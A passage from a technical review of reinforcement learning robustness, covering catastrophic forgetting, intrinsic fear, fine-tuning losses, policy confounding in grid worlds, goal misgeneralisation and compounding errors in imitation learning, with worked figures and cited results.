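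DQN quickly learned a policy like this, but with more training the policy collapsed into always climbing, and the agent fell off the top. Once falls are rare in the training data, nearly all the remaining examples show that higher positions are better, and nothing prevents the network from extending that trend past the edge. DQN agents also kept failing in CartPole, eventually at a constant rate.

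A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty has no effect once the transitions that contain it have left the buffer. Even with an unlimited buffer, the agent would train on them less and less often. If 100 of a million stored transitions end in a fall, only about one in 300 random batches of 32 contains a fall. Lipton and colleagues tried replaying the catastrophes more often, but this did no better than ordinary DQN.

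They had more success with *intrinsic fear*, which works as follows:

1. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. It never discards the danger states.
2. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers and learns to predict the probability that a catastrophe is close.
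3. The agent subtracts a multiple of this probability from its Q-learning target, which lowers the value of actions that lead toward danger.

On the hill, all the agents with intrinsic fear soon stopped falling. In CartPole, they did far better than DQN, but only with a large enough danger zone. When the zone covered only the last five states before a failure, some runs survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly, apparently because the warning came too late for the agent to keep the pole up. The final version used a zone of 20 states. On the Atari game Seaquest, adding intrinsic fear raised the score but didn't reduce the number of lives lost.

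The method requires someone to specify what counts as a catastrophe, and it assumes that the best policy rarely comes near one. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most the weight on the fear penalty multiplied by the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. With a weight of 0.5 and a probability of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The bound is much weaker if good performance requires operating near catastrophes.

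An agent that has forgotten nothing might still repeat catastrophic actions because its policy is random. *Trial without Error* (2017) distinguishes this from forgetting in a version of Pong where an overseer blocked catastrophic actions but the trained agent kept attempting them. Making the agent always choose its most likely action did not reduce the attempts, but setting the learning rate to zero did. Even after an ordinary agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3 as training continued.

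Stopping training therefore stops the forgetting, but two copies saved at different points in the same run could behave very differently in a state that neither usually visits, even if their scores are equal.

### Losing skills before they are needed

An agent can also lose a skill before it gets a chance to use it. This often happens in *fine-tuning*, where a designer continues training a policy that already has useful skills. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a task into "close" ones, which the agent encounters from the start, and "far" ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. An agent that starts with good skills for the far states can lose them while it practises on the close ones.

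In one experiment, a simulated robot arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object into place, pull a bolt out of a wall and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. Before fine-tuning, the policy could do the last two stages but not the first two. It lost the later skills while learning to hammer and push, and took a long time to regain them. In the end it did no better than an agent trained from scratch.

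Wołczyk and colleagues examined the forgetting in the stage with the wall. After 100,000 training steps, the policy still gave a high probability to the right actions in some states, but its success rate had fallen to zero. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities of the right actions had collapsed along every path that the original policy used. When the agent later relearned the stage, it found a different solution. A larger network did not prevent the forgetting, and having more close states made it worse.

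The same pattern appeared in two video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that had trained only from the seventh room onward got worse at that room while learning the earlier ones. It started to improve again when the agent reached the seventh room after about 20 million steps, but it never regained its original success rate there.

In NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, the starting policy had learned by imitating 115 billion moves of a rule-based program. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so most early fine-tuning data came from that level. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score, which did not recover. Fine-tuning with a method for retaining old skills raised it to more than 10,000.

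In these experiments, the data are narrow because of where episodes begin and how far the agent gets, not because exploration has ended. The experiments support the claim that training in some states can destroy skills in others, but they don't show how often convergence alone does this.

Deliberately changing the task shifts the data even more abruptly. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps, then on parking at other angles. PPO's success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply as soon as the new task began. SAC maintained its performance until about step 1.25 million, by which time its replay buffer held few of the old samples.

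### Why some agents forget little

Gradient descent changes a network in response to errors, so if an agent's value estimates matched their targets exactly, it could keep training on one route forever without forgetting anything. Convergence removes the data that would protect old skills, but it also tends to shrink the updates that erase them.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) provides some evidence for the second effect. The paper starts from the idea that a learner gains no new information by training on data generated from its own predictions. If such training changes those predictions on average, the learner is losing information, and the size of the change measures its tendency to forget. An exact Bayesian learner scores zero even though its parameters change with every observation. In DQN agents learning CartPole, the measure rose and fell with the error in the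 value estimates, and declined once the agents had consolidated what they had learned.

A decline to a low level may not be enough to prevent forgetting. The policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured continued after scores in Pong had levelled off, and the pendulum agent lost half its repertoire while its preferred behaviour was stable. Eliminating forgetting altogether would also slow learning. In regression experiments, Sanati and colleagues found that learning was fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, because the network has to give up some old information to adapt.

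Research on language models offers another reason forgetting can be mild. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training on fixed example answers) on three language-model tasks and one simulated robot task. When both methods improved equally on the new task, reinforcement learning reduced performance on old tasks less. It also changed the policy less, measured by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Across both methods, a larger KL divergence on the new task went with more forgetting.

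Distance does not fully explain forgetting, however. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two training methods shifted a model's distribution of states by almost the same distance, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but had retention ratios of 0.83 and 0.95. The paper attributes the gap to which states the methods trained on.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests that forgetting also depends on the starting policy. In a simplified model, reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training if the initial policy has several modes (separate clusters of likely behaviour), but can forget more if it has only one. A control policy that has settled on one route looks more like the single-mode case, so the encouraging results for language models may not apply to it.

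Language models also have this problem to some extent. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked which problems a model had ever solved during 450 steps of reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, the model had solved about 500 problems at some point but no longer solved about 190 of them. It may have solved some of those 190 by luck, without having a skill to lose. Having the model review problems it had already mastered cut the number to about 155 without reducing how many it ever solved.

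### Keeping old data, and what it costs

In the linear case, Goel and colleagues solve windup by discounting old information only along directions in which new information is arriving, so uncertainty no longer grows in other directions. Recursive least squares can compute these directions exactly. Deep networks have no equally simple equivalent, so designers usually preserve old data instead.

When a buffer is full, something has to go. de Bruin and colleagues compared several rules for deciding what to keep:

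| Rule | What stays in the buffer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | The latest transitions | Exploratory data disappear as exploration fades |
| Keep everything | All transitions | Uses the most memory, and can reduce accuracy on the usual path |
| Reservoir sampling | A random sample of everything so far | A small buffer may represent the current policy poorly |
| Keep exploration | Mostly transitions with strong exploration noise | Brings little benefit if exploration never fades |
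| Keep surprises | Mostly transitions that the critic predicts badly | Discards well-predicted states for good, and favours noisy data |

Reservoir sampling stores the i-th transition with probability C/i, where C is the buffer's capacity, and overwrites a random old one. Every transition so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. With a capacity of 10,000 transitions and 200 steps per episode, the buffer still holds about 250 transitions from the first 50 episodes after 2,000 episodes, whereas a first-in-first-out buffer holds none. On the pendulum, reservoir sampling worked as well as keeping every transition. It also worked well on the ball task at 200 decisions per second, where the exploration rule did almost as well.

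No rule for choosing which data to keep was best on every task. On six simulated robot tasks with constant exploration, the alternatives to first-in-first-out brought limited gains, and the best scores always came from agents that discarded some data. For a two-jointed arm, the best buffer held less than a tenth of the data. In separate tests with artificial transitions, the age of the data alone did little harm. The main drawbacks of keeping old data are that it takes up memory and makes one network fit a wider range of states.

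Fine-tuned policies usually need protection in states that the agent isn't currently visiting. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two penalties that keep the new policy π close to the original policy π\*. Both use the KL divergence, but they average it over different states:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(s)\,\|\,\pi(s))\big] \qquad L_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(s)\,\|\,\pi(s))\big]$$

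Behavioural cloning trains the agent to copy the original policy in a buffer of states from the original training. Kickstarting does the same in the states that the current policy visits. In the robot task, cloning preserved the later skills, and the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time. Kickstarting failed completely, because it made the agent copy the original policy in the early stages, where that policy had never learned what to do, and did not protect the agent's skills in the later ones.

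Kickstarting did best on the overall NetHack score, since the original policy was already reasonable in the states the agent was visiting, but it did poorly at preserving the agent's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. The agent did not reach the puzzle early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting's penalty did not cover it, whereas cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle throughout.

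*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models. A KL penalty on inputs from the current task prevents forgetting only if these inputs are similar enough to the old ones. To control forgetting more generally, the penalty has to use text that the old model generated, which means storing that model, sampling from it and running it again during training.

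Designers without old data can use *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original behaviour. It adds less computation than cloning, but Wołczyk and colleagues found that it consistently did worse than the other successful methods. All of these methods can also preserve poor behaviour. If the original policy acts badly in some states, penalising departures from it there keeps the agent from improving, and the designer may not know in advance which states those are.

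## Habits that work only on the usual path

Besides causing forgetting, narrow data can harm a policy by making some of the agent's information redundant. If two observations always occur together on the agent's usual path, a network can learn to use only one of them, which may be misleading off that path. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named the cause *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* and worked out its mathematics.

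In one example, an office robot fetches coffee and makes copies. It can reach the coffee machine by a direct corridor or by a longer route through the printer room, so it normally enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with copies instead. This is a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation because the longer route was available throughout training, but the robot didn't normally take it to get coffee.

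### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues built a small maze where this happens. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel to the far end, which has a green goal and a purple goal. The reward is +1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other one, and −0.1 for every move. The agent can always observe its location, but it sees the signal only at the start, so its network receives a stack of past observations to help it remember.

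Several routes are equally short. Suppose the agent settles on taking the upper path to the end after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the first move on, its location reveals the signal, so it can head for the green goal whenever it is on the upper path and always be right.

The value of remembering the signal shrinks toward zero as the agent takes the matching path more often. Suppose the two signals are equally likely and the agent takes the matching path with probability p. If it picks its goal by location alone, it is right with probability p, so its average reward at the goal is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. An agent that remembers the signal gets 1, so memory is worth 2(1 − p) per episode. This is 1 when the agent chooses its path at random, 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0.02 when p is 0.99. Because gradient ascent tends to strengthen a small initial preference between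 equally good options, p can rise even though neither path is better.

Suau and colleagues tested this habit by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that relied on location alone would go to the wrong goal after every slip and do worse than one that picked a goal at random. Agents trained with PPO on the maze without ice lost much of their return on the icy version. The ice changes the dynamics, but it only forces the agent onto a route it could have taken in the original maze.

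The policy with the bad habit is optimal in the training maze. It earns exactly as much reward as a policy that remembers the signal throughout, so the reward does not favor the more robust policy.

### How much information a policy needs

To define the problem precisely, Suau and colleagues treat a state s as a set of variables. In the T-Maze, these are all the locations, signals and actions of the episode so far. A *state representation* Φ(s) keeps some of the variables and drops the others. It is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict what happens next, for every state and every action:

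$$R(s,a)=R(\Phi(s),a) \qquad \sum_{s''\in\{s'\}^{\Phi}} T(s''\mid s,a)=\Pr(\Phi(s')\mid \Phi(s),a)$$

R is the reward and T is the probability of moving from one state to another. The sum covers all the next states that have the same representation as s′. If two states look the same under Φ, then each action must bring the same reward in both and lead to the same next representations with the same probabilities. A Markov representation is *minimal* if dropping any variable would break one of these conditions. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

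A *π-Markov* representation has to meet the same conditions only in the states that the policy π visits, and only for the actions that π takes there. It is *π-minimal* if no variable can be removed without violating these weaker conditions. With the two-path policy, location alone is π-minimal from the first move on. If a policy never leaves the start, its π-minimal representation contains no variables.

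Suau and colleagues prove that for any minimal representation, there is a π-Markov one that needs no extra variables and sometimes needs fewer. A smaller representation can help when memory or data are limited. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a policy's visitation distribution to compress a task. In one example, an endless chain of squares collapses into a single abstract state if the policy always moves right, but not if it always moves left.

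A π-minimal representation can also contain variables that have nothing to do with the task. If the agent always starts in the same square, follows a fixed route and never slips, it can work out its position from the elapsed time. For example, an agent in the small grid could go from M1 to M5 through the top row by moving up, right four times, then down, and it could choose all six moves by counting steps. If a gust held it in place during the third move, it would make its last move from T4 instead of T5 and end up in M4, with no rule for a seventh move.

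### Observed and imposed locations

Location predicts the reward in the T-Maze because the policy links it to the signal. To separate this kind of prediction from a causal relation, Suau and colleagues use the *do-operator*, a notation for intervening in a system instead of just watching it. Writing do(Φ(s)) means setting the variables in Φ to certain values and then considering every state with those values, whether or not the policy ever visits it. A policy π *confounds* a representation if, for some state and action, observing and intervening give different answers:

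$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a) \quad\text{or}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a)\neq \Pr{}^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

In their example, the agent reaches a goal at step 8. If it follows the optimal policy and we observe it at the green goal, the signal must have been green:

$$R^{\pi^*}(L_8=\text{green goal})=+1 \qquad R^{\pi^*}(\mathrm{do}(L_8=\text{green goal}))=\pm1$$

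If we instead pick the agent up and put it at the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, so the agent's location no longer determines whether the reward is +1 or −1. A push or a patch of ice has much the same effect, because it changes the agent's location without changing the signal.

Their main theorem connects this definition to the earlier ones. If a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables of a minimal representation, then π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction:

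1. Suppose that π does not confound the smaller representation. Observing and intervening then always give the same rewards and transitions.
2. Intervening covers every state that shares the representation, including those that π never visits. The representation therefore predicts correctly in all of them, which makes it Markov.
3. But a minimal representation has no variable to spare, so a smaller one cannot be Markov.

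An agent therefore can't safely drop a necessary variable just because its own behaviour has made that variable redundant. In some state, the shortened representation will give a wrong prediction. The definition of confounding covers the agent that counts its moves, but the theorem doesn't, because the clock is not part of the minimal representation.

Neither the theorem nor the definition implies that an agent will learn the shortened representation. Suau and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest when the agent has committed to a policy and uses a function such as a neural network, which, unlike a table, can learn to ignore an input. Until the agent commits, its policy keeps changing, and so do the correlations that the policy creates. Afterward, the agent may forget that a variable used to matter.

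### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues tested PPO and DQN in the T-Maze and two other small environments, with ten runs of each. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end, but its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key. In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of two rows and seven columns and observes both its row and column. Diversion requires no memory, so it tests whether an agent can learn to ignore something it currently observes.

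| Environment | What the agent can learn to ignore | What it can use instead | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Being on the upper or lower path | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has passed the key | How far along the corridor it is | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | Which column it is in | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

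In all three, PPO's returns at first rose in both the training and test versions. Then, as the agent committed to one route, its test return fell while its training return stayed high. The convergence account predicts this loss of robustness, which a simple failure to learn would not produce.

To check that confounding was the cause, Suau and colleagues fed the T-Maze policy the same stack of observations twice at several points in training, once with the true signal and once with the other colour. They then measured the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. Before training, the signal had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, the agent relied strongly on the signal in the upper right corner, where it chooses its goal. This reliance had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's effect at the start of the maze kept growing.

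With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, DQN still performed optimally in both versions of all three environments long after converging. With a buffer of 10,000, its performance on the test versions declined. DQN's exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps, so the small buffer contained no exploratory data after step 30,000. The listed settings imply a run of about 100,000 steps, so the large buffer would never have discarded anything. These results support the idea that old data protect against confounding, but they don't show that off-policy learning would still protect the agent once those data were gone.

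Continued randomness helped in two of the three environments. In the T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer stayed robust when ε ended at 0.1 instead of 0, and PPO stayed robust when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The results in Diversion were similar. In Key2Door, neither kind of randomness was enough to keep the agents robust, probably because random actions rarely take an agent most of the way to the door without the key, the situation in which it would have to remember.

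Suau and colleagues designed these environments to expose the problem, and they did not study its extent in more realistic settings. But they interpret some earlier findings as special cases of the problem, such as Atari agents that score well by memorising sequences of actions.

Larger systems also show signs of similar behaviour. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) examined MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment. The model predicted poorly for policies it had not been trained on. MuZero partly avoids this weakness because its planning favours actions to which its policy already assigns a high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

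*MOON* (2026) studies agents that use images to follow written directions through a scene. Right after a deviation from the route, an expert almost always turns, going straight in only 1.9% of cases. The trained policies went straight in 48.1% of cases, about as often as when they were on the route (49.5%). Clearing their stored history at that point cut the figure to 10.9%. But replacing the history with one from a different scene made little difference, so the agents were probably not relying on a specific correlation like the one between path and signal. The result shows a harmful habit in a more realistic task but doesn't establish that policy confounding caused it.

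### The role of the advantage function

PPO's failures in the grid worlds may have depended on an implementation detail. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage function can protect policy-gradient methods against confounding. If the agent's representation omits a variable, the average value that the advantage subtracts covers all the states the representation lumps together, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Suau shows that the advantage then equals

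$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde{Q}\big)$$

P is the share of this state-action pair among all pairs with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. The factor 1 − P appears because a common pair makes up much of the average that the agent subtracts from that pair's value. Common pairs therefore produce smaller updates than rare ones.

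Suau illustrates this with a modified version of Key2Door. The corridor has locations 0 to 6, the agent starts at location 2 and has to go left for the key first, and it can see whether it has the key. The test starts at location 6, next to the door, without the key. For an agent that considers only its location, the figures at location 6 are:

| Probability of taking the best action | Visits on which the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
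|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The first row can serve as a check on the formula. The agent has the key and moves right in 0.832 × 0.5, or 41.6%, of cases. The other 58.4% have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is 0.584 × (1 − 0.477), or 0.305.

The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it, in every row. An agent that trains on raw Q-values therefore reinforces moving right by the full amount each time it arrives with the key. When it moves right without the key, the update is zero, so the mistake never directly makes the move less likely. Because the network's weights affect both situations, moving right can become a habit at location 6 regardless of the key. An agent that trains on advantages corrects the mistake strongly and changes very little after routine successes.

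Subtracting the average does not change the exact gradient. It helps because in practice agents estimate the gradient from small batches, and a batch may contain only one of the states that share a representation. Larger batches should therefore help too, and they did in Key2Door and Diversion, but they had little effect in the T-Maze.

The table also suggests why noise was not enough in the original Key2Door. With two actions, a fully trained agent still takes the best action 90% of the time when 20% of its moves are replaced with random ones. In Suau's version of the corridor, it would arrive at location 6 without the key on roughly one visit in a thousand or fewer, too rarely for even a large correction to help much. Near convergence, the main benefit of the advantage function may be that it shrinks the updates from routine episodes (from 1 to 0.006 in this example), so they overwrite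 less of what the agent learned earlier.

In experiments with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three grid worlds, but agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. In the T-Maze, the Q-value agents eventually took the upper path after every green signal and the lower path after every purple one. The advantage agents kept varying their routes, so their location never became a reliable substitute for the signal.

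This seems to contradict the earlier results, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to normalisation. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the agent is always at location 6 with the key in a batch, and moves right 90% of the time, normalising would turn the advantage of 0.006 into about 0.33, which restores most of the pressure from routine successes. In Key2Door, PPO agents failed the test with normalised advantages and passed it without normalisation.

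The follow-up uses the same kind of deliberately simple environments, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones. The formula also assumes that the agent estimates Q-values at least partly from the returns it actually receives. If the Q-values come instead from a network that ignores the key, they will be wrong. Suau stresses that even where the formula applies, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to rely on the right variables.

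### When a smaller buffer made agents more robust

An experiment on the Atari game Breakout had the opposite result on buffer size. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output, to track what agents relied on during training. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. By the end of training, about 60% of the measured relevance in DQN agents was on the bricks, compared with about 20% in agents trained with PPO or A2C, which are both on-policy actor-critic methods.

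Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN's score fell almost to zero at times during training, while PPO and A2C kept roughly their normal scores. QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, failed like DQN. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on DQN, PPO or A2C.

To find out whether the replay buffer was responsible, Beylier and colleagues trained both DQN variants with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million transitions. The bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. Among DQN agents that performed similarly, those with smaller buffers coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Beylier and colleagues suspected that large buffers make a network more sensitive to bricks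 because the network keeps training on rare but informative brick patterns.

The two findings are compatible because the tests perturb different things. New brick colours change the observation but leave the ball, the paddle and the best action unchanged, so an agent that pays little attention to bricks has an advantage. The ice in the T-Maze changes the agent's actual situation, so it needs the information it has learned to ignore. The confounded T-Maze agent would also look robust in a test like Breakout's. If someone changed the colour in its memory halfway through the maze, it would still go to the right goal, while an agent that used the signal properly would go to the wrong one.

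The Breakout test therefore shows that a designer can't choose a buffer size for general robustness without knowing which perturbations to expect, but it doesn't show that small buffers help an agent recover from an unusual position.

### Correlations that the environment supplies

*Goal misgeneralisation* can look much like policy confounding. It occurs when an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a game where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles skilfully.

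In CoinRun, the coin is correlated with the right-hand end because the designers put it there in the levels they made. Even an agent exploring those levels at random would never find a coin anywhere else. In the T-Maze, location and signal are correlated only because of how the agent behaves, and the correlation disappears if the agent moves at random.

One can test for this difference by letting a random agent play and checking whether the correlation remains. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports such a measurement for Pong, where a trained agent that easily beat its opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible. When a random agent played 100,000 frames, the heights of the opponent and the ball still had a correlation of 99.6%. The game's programmed opponent produces this correlation, so the trained agent's failure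 is not policy confounding, although that agent also relied on the wrong information.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that many agents scored lower on altered versions of 17 Atari games, including simplified ones, and attributed this to learned shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts may come from the games and others from the agents' own habits, and a lower score alone can't show which. In other experiments, researchers know the source because they planted the cue themselves. In *Spurious Tool Use*, for example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant tag on factual questions during training, and the language model then made more unnecessary web searches on maths problems with the same tag.

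The remedy depends on the cause. For goal misgeneralisation, the designer has to change the training environments. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that minimises the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable return, so that rare situations count even if they barely affect the average. Current versions of this method are more robust but still sometimes fail. With policy confounding, the environment already contains the situations that would correct the habit, and the agent needs to keep encountering them or keep learning from old data that include them.

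## How a small deviation becomes a failure

Forgetting and policy confounding can make a policy unreliable off its usual path, but this does no harm while the agent stays on that path. The third premise is that a small perturbation can push the agent off it, and the fourth is that the agent then fails to recover. Both depend on what the agent has learned and how the environment responds to an error.

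### A controller that works only near its path

Suppose a machine's state is a single number x, its distance from the path it should follow. At each step

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$$

where u is the controller's command and a describes what the machine does on its own. If a is above 1, errors grow, as when a pole tips over. If a is below 1, they shrink, as when a hanging pendulum settles. The training data cover only a band that extends a distance δ to either side of the path. Inside the band, the controller has learned the command u = −ax, which removes the whole error in one step. Outside it, the controller has learned nothing and outputs zero.

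| a | Error after the push | One step later | Ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9δ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.1δ | 1.32δ | 6.8δ |
| 0.9 | 1.1δ | 0.99δ | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5δ | 4.5δ | 1.7δ |

Brittleness depends on the dynamics as well as the data. With a = 1.2, the controller corrects a deviation of 0.9δ immediately, but a deviation of 1.1δ grows about sixfold in ten steps. With a = 0.9, the controller has the same gap in its data, but the machine returns to the band unaided, even from 5δ, which takes 16 steps.

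Because the error grows, there is also limited time to recover. Suppose the motor's strongest command is 1.2δ, just enough to cancel an error at the edge of the band when a = 1.2. Full power then shrinks any error smaller than 6δ, so recovery is possible from all of those states. From 1.1δ, one step at full power would leave an error of only 0.12δ. The idle controller lets the error pass 6δ at the tenth step, and after that no policy could bring the machine back.

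A real network rarely outputs exactly zero in unfamiliar states, and its output there affects whether the machine recovers. If it kept applying the command it had learned at the edge of the band, the machine with a = 1.2 would recover from every error below 6δ, despite the gap in the data. If it instead applied u = 0.3x outside the band, the machine with a = 0.9, which is stable on its own, would behave like an uncontrolled machine with a = 1.2, and its error would keep growing.

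Whether a push counts as small depends on the width of the band. Suppose a random disturbance with standard deviation σ hits the machine at every step. If δ is 3σ, each disturbance has only a 0.27% chance of taking the machine out of the band, but the chance that at least one does so over 1,000 steps is 93%. If δ is 5σ, the chance over 1,000 steps is about 0.06%. An agent that met disturbances of this size throughout training would normally have a band several σ wide, so the third premise is most plausible for perturbations larger than those in training or of a different kind.

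### How fast errors grow in trained agents

In a simulator, researchers can measure how a deviation grows directly, by running two copies of an agent from almost identical states and tracking the gap between them. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average rate at which the gap grows, so after t steps the gap is about e^(λt) times its original size. For the one-dimensional machine without a controller, λ is ln a, which is 0.18 when a is 1.2 and −0.11 when a is 0.9.

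*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated these exponents for three agents: SAC, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, small deviations shrank under SAC and TD3 but grew under Dreamer V3. On tasks with a simulated walker and a running cheetah, they grew under all three. When a controller took no actions, the exponent was about zero in every environment, so the growth came from the trained policies. In one example, changing a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different trajectory after about 50 steps and considerably changed the total reward.

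This supports the third premise for complex bodies, since even a tiny perturbation can lead to quite different states. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because two walkers can be completely out of step with each other while both walk well. The gaps grew but stayed within limits, and the agents scored well on average.

### How mistakes compound

The best-known mathematics on this subject comes from *imitation learning*, in which a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, the learner is fitted to these demonstrations alone, so it sees only states the expert visited. Suppose that in those states it picks a wrong action with probability ε, that an episode lasts T steps, and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

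*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it is lost from then on and pays the full cost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

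With ε = 0.001, the learner loses an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because a longer episode has more chances for a mistake and more steps to lose after one. If the learner lost only three steps per mistake, the average losses would be 0.3 and 0.6.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound of this milder kind, uTε. It requires two things:

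- **Recoverable mistakes.** One wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.
- **Accuracy in the learner's own states.** The error rate ε applies to the states that the learner visits, including those it reaches through its own mistakes.

The proof compares a series of hybrid policies in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Letting the learner act for one more step changes the cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. The T changes add up to at most uTε. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than T²ε.

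Recoverability alone is therefore not enough. An expert driver can steer back from the verge, but a learner that has never seen the verge may not know how. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), supplies the missing data:

1. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It then acts in the environment, and the expert labels each state it visits with the right action.
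3. The learner adds these examples to its dataset and retrains, and the cycle repeats.

In the games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and behavioural cloning often does much better. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that the outcome depends on how well the expert's data cover the states the learner visits. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did, the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. C rises as the expert's data narrow, and it becomes infinite once the learner enters a state the expert never visited, which leaves only the quadratic bound. But if the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data can drive ε towards zero, leaving almost no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues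 found that common benchmarks were of this easy kind and that plain cloning did very well on them.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reduces the dependence on T by changing the training objective. The learner maximises the probability it assigns to the expert's actions, and the paper bounds its error over whole trajectories instead of adding up the errors at each step. If the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent it, and one policy is shared across all steps, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's score and the best possible score did not increase with episode length.

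### When actions are continuous

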